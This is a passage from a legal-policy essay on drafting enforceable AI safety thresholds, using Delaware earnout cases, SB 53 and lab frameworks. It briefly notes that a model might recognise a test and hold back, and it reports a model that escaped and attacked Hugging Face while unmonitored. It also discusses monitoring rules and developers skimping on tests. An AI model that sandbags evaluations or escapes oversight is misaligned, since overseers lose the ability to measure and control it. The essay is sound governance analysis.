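For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues used the same formula with casualties instead of dollars, but did not produce a total. Analysts can check an estimate of cybercrime against surveys and insurance claims, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can check estimates of how many people would try, how often they would succeed or how many people they would kill.

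Researchers can still measure uplift in controlled trials. In a 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone. Models have improved greatly since then. Anthropic later ran trials with experts and decided in advance to treat a twofold improvement as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, but Opus 4.6 then appeared slightly less helpful. The samples were small, the results came without confidence intervals, and a model might have recognised the test and held back. If a contract had set the trigger at 2.0, whether a duty applied to Opus 4.5 would have depended on a gap of 0.03, and nobody could have said whether that gap was real.

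A ratio can also exaggerate the danger. An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds. Suppose a model raises the chance of planning an attack correctly from 40% to 80%, while the practical stages together succeed once in 10,000 tries. The overall chance doubles from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 12,500, but it is still tiny. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues would count uplift only at the practical stages, such as obtaining materials. They would trigger the threshold if at least 10% of simulated scenarios exceed a chosen ratio, but experts have not yet produced the estimates needed for such a simulation. They also warn that laboratory automation and biological design software are lowering the practical barriers.

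Anthropic has had trouble applying its own uplift wording. One of its thresholds covers a model that can "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.7 that this language, taken "at face value", already described many models. It considered that reading very literal and a poor match for the risks the policy was about, and expected to revise the text. If a contract used that threshold, a customer could cite Anthropic's statement as evidence of the ordinary meaning, and Anthropic would have to persuade the court to follow the clause's purpose instead.

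### The world without AI

Courts often decide what would have happened otherwise, for example when they award lost profits. They can usually look at the business's earlier accounts or at a similar business that did not suffer the same loss. Once most attackers and defenders use AI, courts will have no such comparison for a threshold that depends on a world without it. Even the $500 billion estimate dates from 2026, so it probably includes some crimes committed with AI's help.

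A drafter can measure additional harm from a fixed baseline or a moving one. Suppose a duty begins at $200 million of additional harm, and a developer releases four models, each adding $60 million to the harm from the one before. If the baseline moves, so that each model is compared with its predecessor, none reaches the threshold. If the baseline is fixed at the year before the first release, the fourth model reaches it, with $240 million.

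OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biological weapons avoids this drift, but the conditions of 2021 get harder to recreate each year. A trial today would have to keep its control group away from search engines that answer questions with AI and from web pages written by AI.

SB 53 has a narrower baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if the public can already find substantially similar information in a source other than an AI model. A court can decide whether this exclusion applies by comparing the model's output with the public source, without estimating what would have happened if the model had not been available. But the comparison does not measure how much a model helps a user by finding the right document and correcting the user's mistakes.

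### Waiting for a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition differs from a measure of expected yearly harm. A million frauds of $2,000 each would cost $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the $1 billion threshold. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $50 billion attack has an expected cost of $50 million a year, but a judge might well consider it a material risk.

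Critics often object that thresholds based on catastrophe take effect too late. The objection holds for any duty that begins when the harm occurs, such as most of SB 53's incident reporting. It is weaker against the law's definition of catastrophic risk, because a risk exists before anyone is hurt. But the state then has to prove a forecast of harm, and the word "material" does not specify how probable the catastrophe must be.

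The same difficulty affects proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. If the ban took effect only after extinction, nobody would be left to enforce it. If it covered any system that might cause extinction, developers would argue that the risk from theirs was too low to count. The International Atomic Energy Agency instead plans its nuclear inspections around measurable precursors, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

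AI drafters can do something similar if they forecast the harm before signing and put only a simpler test in the clause. In the earlier example, the parties would agree on the $200 million limit, the number of attempts and the loss per success. Those figures give a success rate of 4%, so the duty would begin when a model succeeded in more than 4% of attacks on a named set of simulated targets. The parties would still argue about the forecast, but before either knew which answer would help its case. A judge would only have to check the test. The clause would also need a review date, because the assumptions behind the 4% will become outdated.

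Anterola and colleagues want companies to use harm forecasts to help set capability thresholds. For cyberattacks, they propose that companies, at minimum, apply extra safeguards once a model completes the whole 32-step simulated attack with a fixed computing budget and fixed software. No model released before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts in April, and OpenAI classified that model as High. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

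The proposal is clear enough for an auditor to apply, but it does not come from the harm forecast. Anterola and colleagues write that it would stand even if their dollar figures changed. They tried to stop one lucky run from deciding the result by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that requirement. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would therefore trigger the safeguards 40% of the time in a test of 10 attempts and 92% in a test of 50.

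### Measuring the speed of AI progress

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues gave up on estimating harm because nothing comparable has ever happened. They instead used the rate of progress, which all three companies already mention. OpenAI's Critical level includes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained "for several months". Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy (April 2026) refers to an observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Google DeepMind's threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" after a company has used the model to speed up AI development.

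The proposed common threshold is progress at no less than five times the trend rate for at least three months. At that minimum, a developer gains (5 − 1) × 3/12 = 1 extra year of normal progress, the same amount that Anthropic's doubling would add over a full year.

To apply the test, Anterola and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. Two earlier Claude models gave a baseline of 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as the baseline, well short of five times.

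But 2.7 is above Anthropic's own figure of 2. The faster pace had lasted only 134 days and had added about 0.6 years of extra progress, so Anthropic had not yet observed a doubling over a full year. If it expected the pace to continue, the first condition of its threshold would hold, and the dispute would then be about whether automation caused the faster pace.

An auditor can apply the common threshold with simple arithmetic on dated scores, without estimating harm or what would have happened without AI. The parties would still have to agree on the baseline models and the version of the index, since a different choice could change the ratio. The test also lags because it measures progress that a developer made before the newest model was available to help, so the next jump may already be under way when the duty begins.

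The companies' wording also requires AI to be the cause of the acceleration, which a developer could dispute by pointing to new chips or extra staff. Anterola and colleagues suggest that unusually fast progress may justify more safety measures whatever its cause, because other risks would also grow faster. A clause that left out the cause would be much easier to enforce, although it would also apply to a company that sped up only by buying more computing power.

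## When one party controls whether the threshold is reached

A clear threshold is of little use if the party that must act once it is crossed also controls whether anyone sees the crossing. An AI developer decides when to test a model, how hard to try to draw out its abilities, which version to test and whether to release it. The buyer of a business has similar control when part of the price is an earnout, a payment owed only if the business later meets a target. The buyer runs the business after the sale, so its decisions help determine what it owes. Delaware courts have spent years working out what such a buyer may do.

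### A target the buyer wants to miss

The South Korean games publisher Krafton bought a studio called Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, plus an earnout of up to $250 million. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, set out the formula. Once the studio's revenue passed $69.8 million, Krafton owed the sellers $3.12 for each further dollar:

earnout = 3.12 × (revenue − $69.8 million), up to $250 million

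The payment hits its cap at revenue of about $150 million. Between those two figures, every extra dollar of sales cost Krafton at least $2.12 more than it brought in, while sales after the earnout period added nothing to the payment. Krafton therefore had a reason to delay the studio's next game, Subnautica 2. Its finance team forecast that an August 2025 launch would lead to a payment of $191.8 million, while Krafton's analysis valued the studio at about $93.5 million.

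An AI developer can face the same kind of incentive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability, and the safeguards for a model with that ability cost $200 million. A thorough test costs $2 million and finds the ability 90% of the time when it is there. A quick test costs $100,000 and finds it 40% of the time.

| Test | Cost of the test | Chance that the duty applies | Expected total cost |
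|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | $2 million | 45% | $92 million |
| Quick | $0.1 million | 20% | $40.1 million |

The developer saves about $52 million by testing badly, and this can happen without anyone at the company deciding to cheat, because someone only has to approve the smaller budget.

### Duties that depend on intent

The narrowest way to restrain a buyer is to forbid it from missing the earnout target on purpose. Qinetiq, a defence contractor, paid $40 million for the cybersecurity company Cyveillance and promised an earnout of up to $40 million more if revenue reached a certain level. The contract barred Qinetiq from diverting or deferring revenue "with the intent of" reducing the earnout. Revenue fell short, and the sellers sued.

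In *Lazard Technology Partners v. Qinetiq* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the buyer, Qinetiq. It held that a decision breached the clause only if Qinetiq made it at least partly to reduce the earnout, and rejected the sellers' argument that knowing the decision would have that effect was enough. The court also declined to use the general duty of good faith to widen the clause, because the sellers had asked for stronger protection during the negotiations and Qinetiq had refused.

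The version in Krafton's contract was even harder for sellers to use. It barred actions whose "primary business purpose" was to deprive the sellers of the earnout, so a buyer with two motives would breach it only if avoiding the earnout was the main one.

The sellers had unusually good evidence. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, wrote to a colleague that paying would make him a "pushover". He asked ChatGPT for help, and it replied that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He then set up a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the ChatGPT logs. Few buyers leave this much evidence, and a developer that wanted a low test score could explain almost any shortcut as a way to save money or time.

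### What good faith adds

Every Delaware contract contains an implied duty of good faith, but courts apply it sparingly. In *American Capital Acquisition Partners v. LPL Holdings* (2014), LPL had bought Concord and agreed to pay the sellers more if Concord did well. The sellers claimed that LPL had failed to adapt its technology so that Concord could serve LPL's customers. The Court of Chancery dismissed this claim because the sellers could have bargained for such a duty and had not. But it let a second claim proceed, that LPL had moved business from Concord to another of its companies to avoid the payment. The ruling came before trial, so the court assumed the allegations were true.

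A developer bound only by good faith would therefore be at risk if it moved its strongest model to an affiliate just before a test, but probably not if it failed to buy better testing software.

The Delaware Supreme Court set tighter limits in January 2026, in a case about Johnson & Johnson's (J&J) 2019 purchase of Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots. J&J paid $3.4 billion upfront (Potter Anderson, *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*) and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more for milestones that depended on approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (Arnold & Porter, *Efforts and Earnouts*, 2026).

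The contract tied the milestones to "premarket notification", a route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA then closed this route for the first surgical use of Auris's main robot, the iPlatform, and required a more demanding "de novo" review instead. The trial court held that good faith obliged J&J to pursue the new route for the first milestone. It attributed $300 million of its award to J&J's failure to do so, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*.

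Justice Abigail LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, reversed that part. Good faith fills gaps left by events that the parties could not have anticipated, but does not help a party that failed to consider a risk. The FDA had been publicly signalling a change of policy. The contract repeatedly named the old route and put the risk of FDA "developments" on the sellers.

Benchmarks change far more often than FDA approval routes. If a clause names one test and the test's owner withdraws it, a court following this decision is unlikely to make the developer take a harder replacement, because anyone in the field could have foreseen the change. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) advises drafters to plan for a regulator replacing or abolishing the approval they have named, even if this seems remote. An AI clause likewise needs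 to provide for its named tests being replaced or withdrawn.

### Efforts, measured inward or outward

J&J still lost most of the case because the contract also required "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the milestones. This standard was inward-looking, meaning that J&J had to match its own usual practice for "priority medical device products" with similar commercial potential and at a similar stage.

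According to *Regulatory Shift Was Foreseeable* (2026), J&J argued that the trial court had taken away discretion that the contract gave it. The Supreme Court disagreed, reading the word "priority" to mean that J&J could not move the robots down its list whenever profit or competition gave it a reason to. J&J still had to make the required efforts toward the remaining milestones even though the iPlatform now faced the harder review, because the change did not materially affect the time and cost of clearance.

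The court also upheld a finding of fraud, based on a false statement by the company's chief executive. The final judgment two weeks later was about $811 million. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers, describes it as the largest earnout award in Delaware's history.

An outward-looking standard compares the buyer's efforts with those of other companies. In 2018, the drug maker Alexion bought Syntimmune for $400 million, plus up to $800 million more if an antibody treatment met certain milestones. Alexion promised to put in the effort that similar biopharmaceutical companies typically would for similar products. AstraZeneca later bought Alexion, which then stopped developing the treatment.

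In *Shareholder Representative Services v. Alexion* (2024), the Court of Chancery compared Alexion with a hypothetical company of its size and found that such a company would have continued with the same drug. Alexion had stopped partly to deliver savings promised in the AstraZeneca merger, a reason a typical company would not have had. The ruling is a trial court's reading of one detailed definition, so it carries less weight than the Supreme Court's decision on J&J.

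Under the inward standard, J&J could not treat Auris worse than its other priority products. Under the outward standard, Alexion could not use pressures peculiar to itself as an excuse. But either standard is easy to meet when the practices it uses as a benchmark are poor, whether those are the company's own or the whole industry's.

### Leaving control with the sellers

Krafton's contract with the sellers of Unknown Worlds gave three executives "operational control" of the studio, including its launches, for as long as any of them worked there. Krafton could fire them only for cause, such as an "intentional act of dishonesty". An expert witness on contract design testified that this control was the sellers' main protection, because Krafton gained from delay.

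In the summer of 2025, Krafton locked the studio out of its account on Steam, where it sold its games, and then fired all three executives. Krafton first said it fired them because they planned to release the game too early. After the sellers sued, it instead cited the founders' reduced roles and the executives' mass downloads of company files.

The court rejected these reasons. It required proof that an executive had set out to deceive Krafton, and Krafton had long known that the two founders were working less. The contract did not require them to stay. If one of them left, the formula deducted $1 million from the revenue that counted, which lowered the earnout by at most $3.12 million.

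If an AI developer owes a small fee for a missed test, a court may read the fee as the agreed price of not testing. The clause should state that paying the fee does not excuse the developer from the test.

In March 2026 the court reinstated the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill, restored his control of the launch, and extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, the length of his absence. It left the question of whether Krafton had acted with the forbidden "primary business purpose" to a second phase, but the parties settled in July before that phase reached a decision. Wilson reported in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* that Gill stepped down again and that the developers would get larger bonuses. The game had by then sold 4 million copies in early access (Parreno, 2026, *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated*).

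The sellers had won the first phase without having to prove Krafton's main purpose. They had to show that Krafton had taken away control that the contract gave to someone else, and the firings and the locked account were documented.

### Turning these duties into testing duties

A drafter cannot copy these clauses word for word, because earnout sellers want the buyer to reach the milestone, whereas the public does not want a model to reach a safety threshold. The developer may also want to miss the threshold, as Krafton wanted to miss its revenue target. People outside the company want to find out whether the model has the dangerous ability. If J&J's efforts clause applied to a biological weapons threshold, it would oblige the developer to try to build a model that helps people make such weapons.

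A clause that forbids acting with the intent of avoiding the threshold can also forbid steps that make the model safer. For example, a developer might remove virology papers from its training data so that the model will stay below the threshold. The clause should forbid only steps that lower the model's measured ability without lowering its real ability, such as testing a weakened version or stopping the tests when the scores start to rise.

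| Duty | What the developer owes | What the other side has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | No step meant to make the model look weaker than it is | Motive, usually from internal messages |
| Inward efforts | Testing as hard as the developer tests abilities it advertises | The developer's practice elsewhere in the company |
| Outward efforts | Testing as hard as a comparable developer would | Practice at other companies |
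| Specific duties | Named tests on named dates, with a minimum effort | That the developer missed one |
| Acceleration | The safeguards, as if the model had reached the threshold | That the developer breached a testing duty |

An intent standard would excuse too much because it would not cover honest mistakes, which may include some of the worst failures. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped and attacked Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

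The inward standard is more promising because AI companies work hard to score well on tests whose results they want to publish. OpenAI announced that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software built around features of OpenAI's own models. Under an inward clause, OpenAI would have to give a model the same sort of help when testing it for hacking or weapons skills. The evidence would be in the company's budgets and logs. The clause needs a word like J&J's "priority", or the developer could choose its most neglected product as the comparison.

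An outward standard has less evidence to draw on, because few companies build frontier models and much of their testing is private. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 review by the research group METR, which found that only nine of twelve published safety policies had requirements on how often to test. They also warn that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, its competitors come under pressure to do the same. If the industry did so, an outward standard would weaken too. It would still let a judge disregard reasons peculiar to one developer, such as a launch date or a planned stock market listing.

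Specific duties are the easiest to enforce. They could include:

- a test before the model's first large-scale use inside the company, and another before release;
- a new test whenever further training or a new tool could have made the model more capable;
- a minimum elicitation effort, with safety filters off and the strongest version the developer has;
- a number of attempts that the developer fixes before it sees any results;
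- records of every run, including those it abandoned.

OpenAI already accepts a duty somewhat like the second. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and to revise them if later training changes what a model can do.

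A list like this goes out of date, and a developer may do what it requires and nothing more. It works best with an efforts standard, so the list sets a minimum and the developer still has to look for abilities nobody thought of when signing.

When the developer gains from reaching a threshold, as under the old AGI clause, the contract should instead limit the number of attempts, forbid training on the test's tasks, and let the other party repeat the test.

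### Making a skimped test expensive

If a developer breaches a testing duty, the other side may be unable to show what a proper test would have found. Acceleration avoids this problem by treating the threshold as reached. In an earnout, it usually means the buyer must pay the full amount at once.

The effect depends on how often someone catches the breach. In the earlier example, the quick test saves $52 million. If a developer caught skimping must apply the $200 million safeguards, with no way to avoid them, skimping stops saving money on average once an auditor catches it about one time in three.

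A softer version is a rebuttable presumption, which treats the threshold as reached until the developer proves otherwise. The developer could then lift the duty by running the thorough test late. This seems fairer, but a developer caught skimping would lose much less. If the two tests miss the ability independently of each other, the auditor would have to catch skimping about 93% of the time before running the thorough test at the start would cost the developer less. A drafter who prefers the presumption should therefore add a minimum period for keeping the safeguards in place.

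Courts may refuse to enforce a consequence that is out of all proportion to the breach, because contract law does not generally let parties punish each other. An order to apply safeguards is easier to defend than a large payment, since it is meant to protect people while nobody knows what the model can do. Acceleration should also be limited to serious failures, so that a report that arrives a day late does not have the same result as a skipped test.

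### Rewriting the threshold

A company that writes its own framework can avoid a threshold even more simply, by changing the text. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic named cyberattacks as a capability that could pose serious risks, but wrote that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either. Anthropic still tests for these skills, but the policy does not commit it to any safeguards if it finds them.

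Anthropic had never set a working threshold, so it did not remove one. An enforcer could have enforced little under the old version either, for much the same reason that the worker in *Petze* could not collect his 5% of profits. A drafter who has to postpone a threshold can name a provisional one that applies automatically if the company has not set a better one by a certain date.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its requirements when a rival's high-risk system lacks comparable safeguards, on four conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The announcement does not specify what they must be more protective than, although the rival's safeguards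 are the natural comparison.

OpenAI decides whether its rivals' systems are high-risk, whether their safeguards are comparable and whether the other conditions hold, although it does not control what those rivals release. The public acknowledgement is the only condition an outsider can easily check. The power would be much harder to misuse if an independent body had to confirm the rest.

The same 2025 update moved the risk of large-scale persuasion by AI out of the framework, to be handled through other policies. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the update also cut the first version's four risk levels to two. It warns readers not to rely on OpenAI's own list of changes because the list is incomplete, so an auditor has to compare the full texts.

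### The rewrite after Astra

OpenAI announced its next revision on 18 August 2026, eleven days after its first warning about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called it a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used milder wording, promising to "evolve" the framework and involve external organisations.

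The announcement also described new practices, some of which are closer to enforceable duties than the framework is. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is "of Sol capability or higher". Using a named model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the capability threshold is more concrete than using the word "significant", but OpenAI did not specify which abilities count or how to compare a model that is still in training.

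Another practice is a rule-out standard with a time limit. If the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert and staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". An auditor could use time-stamped logs to check whether they complied. A framework that adopted this standard would make a stronger commitment by replacing "expected to" with "must".

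OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework seems to remain in force, since the company does not appear to have published a new one by early December 2026. At the end of September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It also argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research to deployment.

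### What the law says about one-sided changes

A party to an ordinary contract cannot change the contract alone unless its terms give that party the power to do so. An unlimited power to change a promise can make the promise worthless, so courts tend to read limits into that power.

The closest parallel to a safety framework may be a job security policy. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other posts if their jobs disappeared. It said it would keep the policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. Pacific Bell ended the policy in 1992 without showing that such a change had occurred. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court allowed this because the policy had no fixed end date and had lasted a reasonable time, the company had given reasonable notice, and the managers lost no benefits they had already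 earned.

Suppose a customer's purchase agreement includes a developer's framework. Under the reasoning in *Asmus*, the customer probably could not stop the developer from weakening the framework for future models if the developer gave fair notice. The customer would have a better case if the developer weakened a duty that a model had already triggered.

Posting a new version online may not be enough notice. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a telephone company could not bind a customer to new terms it had only posted on its website, because he had no duty to keep checking. A customer can avoid both disputes by attaching a dated copy of the framework to the contract and agreeing that later versions apply only if they are at least as strict.

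SB 53 gives the public less protection than that. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, but it can change the text without approval or advance notice. It must then publish a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for that justification. A justification that misled the public about catastrophic risk could still breach the ban on false statements.

Suppose a framework requires safeguards once a model scores 80% on a test. On 1 March a model scores 82%. The next day the developer raises the threshold to 90%, and publishes the change on 1 April. The Attorney General would argue that the duty arose on 1 March and that the developer broke the framework then in force. The developer might reply that no duty arose until it formally classified the model, by which time the threshold was 90%. SB 53 does not clearly settle which version of the framework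 governs.

OpenAI's SB 53 document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, describes the Preparedness Framework as a separate text that OpenAI will "continue to use and evolve". OpenAI could therefore argue that it may rewrite the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels without giving California a justification, unless the change also alters the governance document. Blockport reports that the OpenAI employees who can propose changes to that document include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel.

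A legislature could close most of these gaps with two rules. First, the version of a threshold in force when a developer begins training a model would govern that model, unless a later version is stricter. Second, a change that weakens a threshold would take effect only a fixed period after the developer published it, so that the regulator could object first.

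## Experts, arbitrators, regulators and courts as deciders

A developer that runs its own tests has less power over a threshold if someone else decides what the results prove. A contract can give that decision to an expert, who answers a defined technical question, or to an arbitrator, a private judge who can usually hear the whole dispute. A statute can give it to a regulator or a court.

| Decider | What it may decide | How it gets evidence | Speed | Review by a court |
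|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party | Whatever the contract leaves to it | Its own records | Days | Was the decision honest or, under some clauses, reasonable? |
| Expert | The technical question in the contract | Its own examination, unless the contract limits it | Often 30 to 45 days in merger contracts | In Delaware, the court decides how far the expert's authority goes |
| Arbitrator | Usually the facts, the meaning of the contract and the remedy | Documents, witnesses and hearings | Months, sometimes years | Narrow: fraud, bias or exceeding the arbitrator's powers, rarely a legal mistake |
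| Regulator | What the statute allows | Legal power to demand documents and sometimes access to the model | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | Depends on the statute |
| Court | Facts, law and remedies | Compulsory disclosure and sworn witnesses | Months or years, faster for urgent orders | Appeal |

### One party's own judgment

Some contracts make a duty depend on whether one party is satisfied. Under an honest-satisfaction test, that party may refuse for any genuine reason, however eccentric. Under a reasonable-satisfaction test, it may refuse only if a reasonable person in its position would.

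In *Gibson v. Cranage* (Michigan, 1878), a father had agreed to pay for a portrait of his dead daughter only if he was satisfied with it. He disliked it, and the court let him refuse it without asking whether other people would have liked it. In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), General Motors' representative rejected a factory's aluminium walls because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. The contract made the owner's decision on "artistic effect" final, but because the walls were for a factory, a federal appeals court asked whether a reasonable person would have been satisfied with them, and the supplier won.

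Section 228 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts gives preference to the reasonable-person test whenever a court can practicably apply it, but the parties can override this with clear wording.

A company's internal safety group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, most resembles a contract party judging whether it is honestly satisfied. The "holistic judgment" in OpenAI's governance framework gives outsiders no standard for calling a classification unreasonable, and the company saves money if it concludes that a model is below the High threshold.

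If a customer wrote OpenAI's framework into a purchase agreement, a court would probably require OpenAI's judgments about hacking ability to be reasonable, because other engineers can assess them. For biological weapons, where experts have not agreed on a measure, the court would be more likely to require only that the judgments be honest. The customer could show that a judgment was unreasonable with a second expert's report, but to show dishonesty it would need messages like the ones Krafton's chief executive wrote. A drafter can avoid uncertainty about which test applies by writing "in the developer's reasonable judgment".

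Delaware judges review the ruling of one party's committee before accepting it. Jason Terrell, a former director of the drug company Kiromic, claimed stock options under several agreements, one of which sent disputes about its interpretation to a committee of Kiromic's board. The committee decided that it had exclusive authority over the question and that the latest agreement had cancelled any earlier options. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed Terrell's case. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that the committee should decide first, but reversed the dismissal because the judge had not meaningfully reviewed the committee's conclusions.

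### Experts and arbitrators

Whether the decider acts as an expert or an arbitrator can determine who wins a dispute. When Informa bought the publisher Penton in 2016, the contract divided certain tax benefits between buyer and seller. Informa owed the seller a refund of about $600,000 if $40 million of deductions belonged to the period before the sale, and roughly $16 million if they belonged to the period after it.

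The contract sent such disputes to the accountants Ernst & Young, acting "as an accounting expert only and not as an arbitrator". They had 45 days. Each side could make one written presentation and one written reply, with no witnesses. The seller wanted to add term sheets from the negotiations, and Informa objected.

In *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2018) held that the contract called for an expert determination by accountants rather than arbitration. An arbitrator could have decided whether to read the term sheets, but with an expert determination the court had to interpret the contract's limits on evidence. Laster ruled that those limits excluded the term sheets. The lawsuit took more than seven months, and the accountants had not yet started their 45-day job.

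Laster relied on *Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse* (2017), a dispute over a purchase price adjustment of more than $2 billion. Westinghouse wanted an independent auditor to decide whether the seller's past accounting had complied with general accounting rules. The auditor had 30 days, could consider only written submissions, and had to give a "brief written statement". The Delaware Supreme Court held that the parties had not given such a broad question to an expert whose role was so limited.

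The title a contract gives the decider does not settle whether that person is an expert or an arbitrator. In *ArchKey Intermediate Holdings Inc. v. Mona* (2023), as described on Mondaq, the contract called the accountant an "arbitrator", but the court held that its terms described an expert. In *Agiliance, Inc. v. Resolver SOAR, LLC* (2019), the Delaware Court of Chancery found an arbitration where one side had argued for an expert determination.

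The governing law matters too. Laster cited a survey finding that 24 American states still distinguish experts from arbitrators, 22 no longer do, and the law in four is unclear. Weil's *Post-Closing Purchase Price Adjustment Mechanics* cites a New York City Bar report suggesting that many deal lawyers do not know the difference.

An expert is well suited to deciding whether a capability threshold has been met because an expert can investigate. In 1910 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a valuation of Omaha's waterworks by a panel of engineers who had examined the company's books without a city representative present. Arbitrators who did this would have committed misconduct, but the parties had chosen experts who could inform themselves in their own way. A drafter who copies an accountant clause from a merger contract may lose this advantage. Penton's clause barred the accountants from basing their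 decision on "an independent review", and similar words in an AI contract could stop the expert from testing the model.

An expert must also do what the contract requires. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), the contract named a method for measuring the density of gas oil and made an inspector's result binding. The inspector used a more precise method instead. The English Court of Appeal held that the result did not bind the parties, because they had agreed to a measurement by the named method. If an AI expert improved on a test harness named in a contract, the whole determination could fail to bind the parties for the same reason. The contract can prevent this by letting the expert replace an outdated method after notifying both sides.

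### The second dispute

Suppose a contract lets an expert determine "whether the model can break into hardened targets without human help". The expert sets up 20 company networks, and the model breaks into 18. The developer argues that the networks were not "hardened" because nobody was watching them for intruders. The customer replies that ordinary defences are enough.

The customer will say this is a technical question for the expert, while the developer will say it is a question about what the contract means and ask a court to decide it. If the court agrees with the developer, the expert may have to build new networks and repeat the test, and the developer will have gained several months without the safeguards.

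1WorldSync, the buyer, and Webata, the seller, disputed an earnout based on annual recurring revenue. 1WorldSync left out some revenue from add-ons and free offers, which Webata argued the contract's definition included. 1WorldSync said this was a calculation for the accountants. Mondaq's *Calculation or Interpretation* reports that a Delaware judge kept the case in court because the contract let the accountants decide only particular factual disputes.

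A dispute clause can leave unclear who decides what it covers. In Terrell's case, the clause reserved any "dispute regarding the interpretation" of the agreement for the committee. The Delaware Court of Chancery noted that interpreting the clause would itself be such a dispute. The judge called this a "Mobius strip" and sent the question to the committee.

The drafter can solve most of this in two sentences. The first should authorize the expert to interpret listed technical terms, such as "hardened" and "without human help". The second should specify who decides whether a dispute falls within the expert's authority. An engineer is likely to understand "hardened" better than a judge does, although a developer may reasonably worry about letting an engineer interpret a contract.

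### What a panel clause has to settle

The published terms for the panel that would have verified AGI for OpenAI and Microsoft left most of these points open.

| Item | A workable term | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Each side names an expert within ten days; a named institution picks the third and fills any empty seat | One side stalls by appointing nobody |
| Conflicts | Experts disclose recent employers, research funding and shares before they start | The losing side attacks the result afterwards |
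| Access | The panel gets the unfiltered model, the test logs and a budget for its own tests | The panel has to rely on the developer's summary |
| Deadline | 45 days, with temporary safeguards in the meantime | The developer profits from delay |
| Deadlock | The clause names the result that applies if the panel disagrees or runs out of time | Nobody knows whether the duty applies |
| Review | A court can correct legal errors and departures from instructions, but technical findings only for obvious error | The parties argue about how much the court may reopen |

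The parties should also attach the experts' engagement letter to the contract. In *Penton*, the parties had agreed on the question, the list of deductions and which people at Ernst & Young would do the work. But the work could not start, because the contract also required the parties to agree on the terms of engagement, and they disagreed about the evidence.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because a few AI companies employ or fund many of the specialists. Disclosure at the start at least makes the other side object early. In a Delaware case, the sellers' representative alleged after losing an earnout arbitration that the arbitrator had an undisclosed conflict, according to McCarter & English's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB*. The representative also argued on appeal that the arbitrator had been an expert with a narrower job. The Delaware Supreme Court held in February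 2026 that the sellers' bad-faith claims were within the arbitration clause.

The voting rule can matter as much as the standard of proof. Suppose each of the three experts on a panel is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

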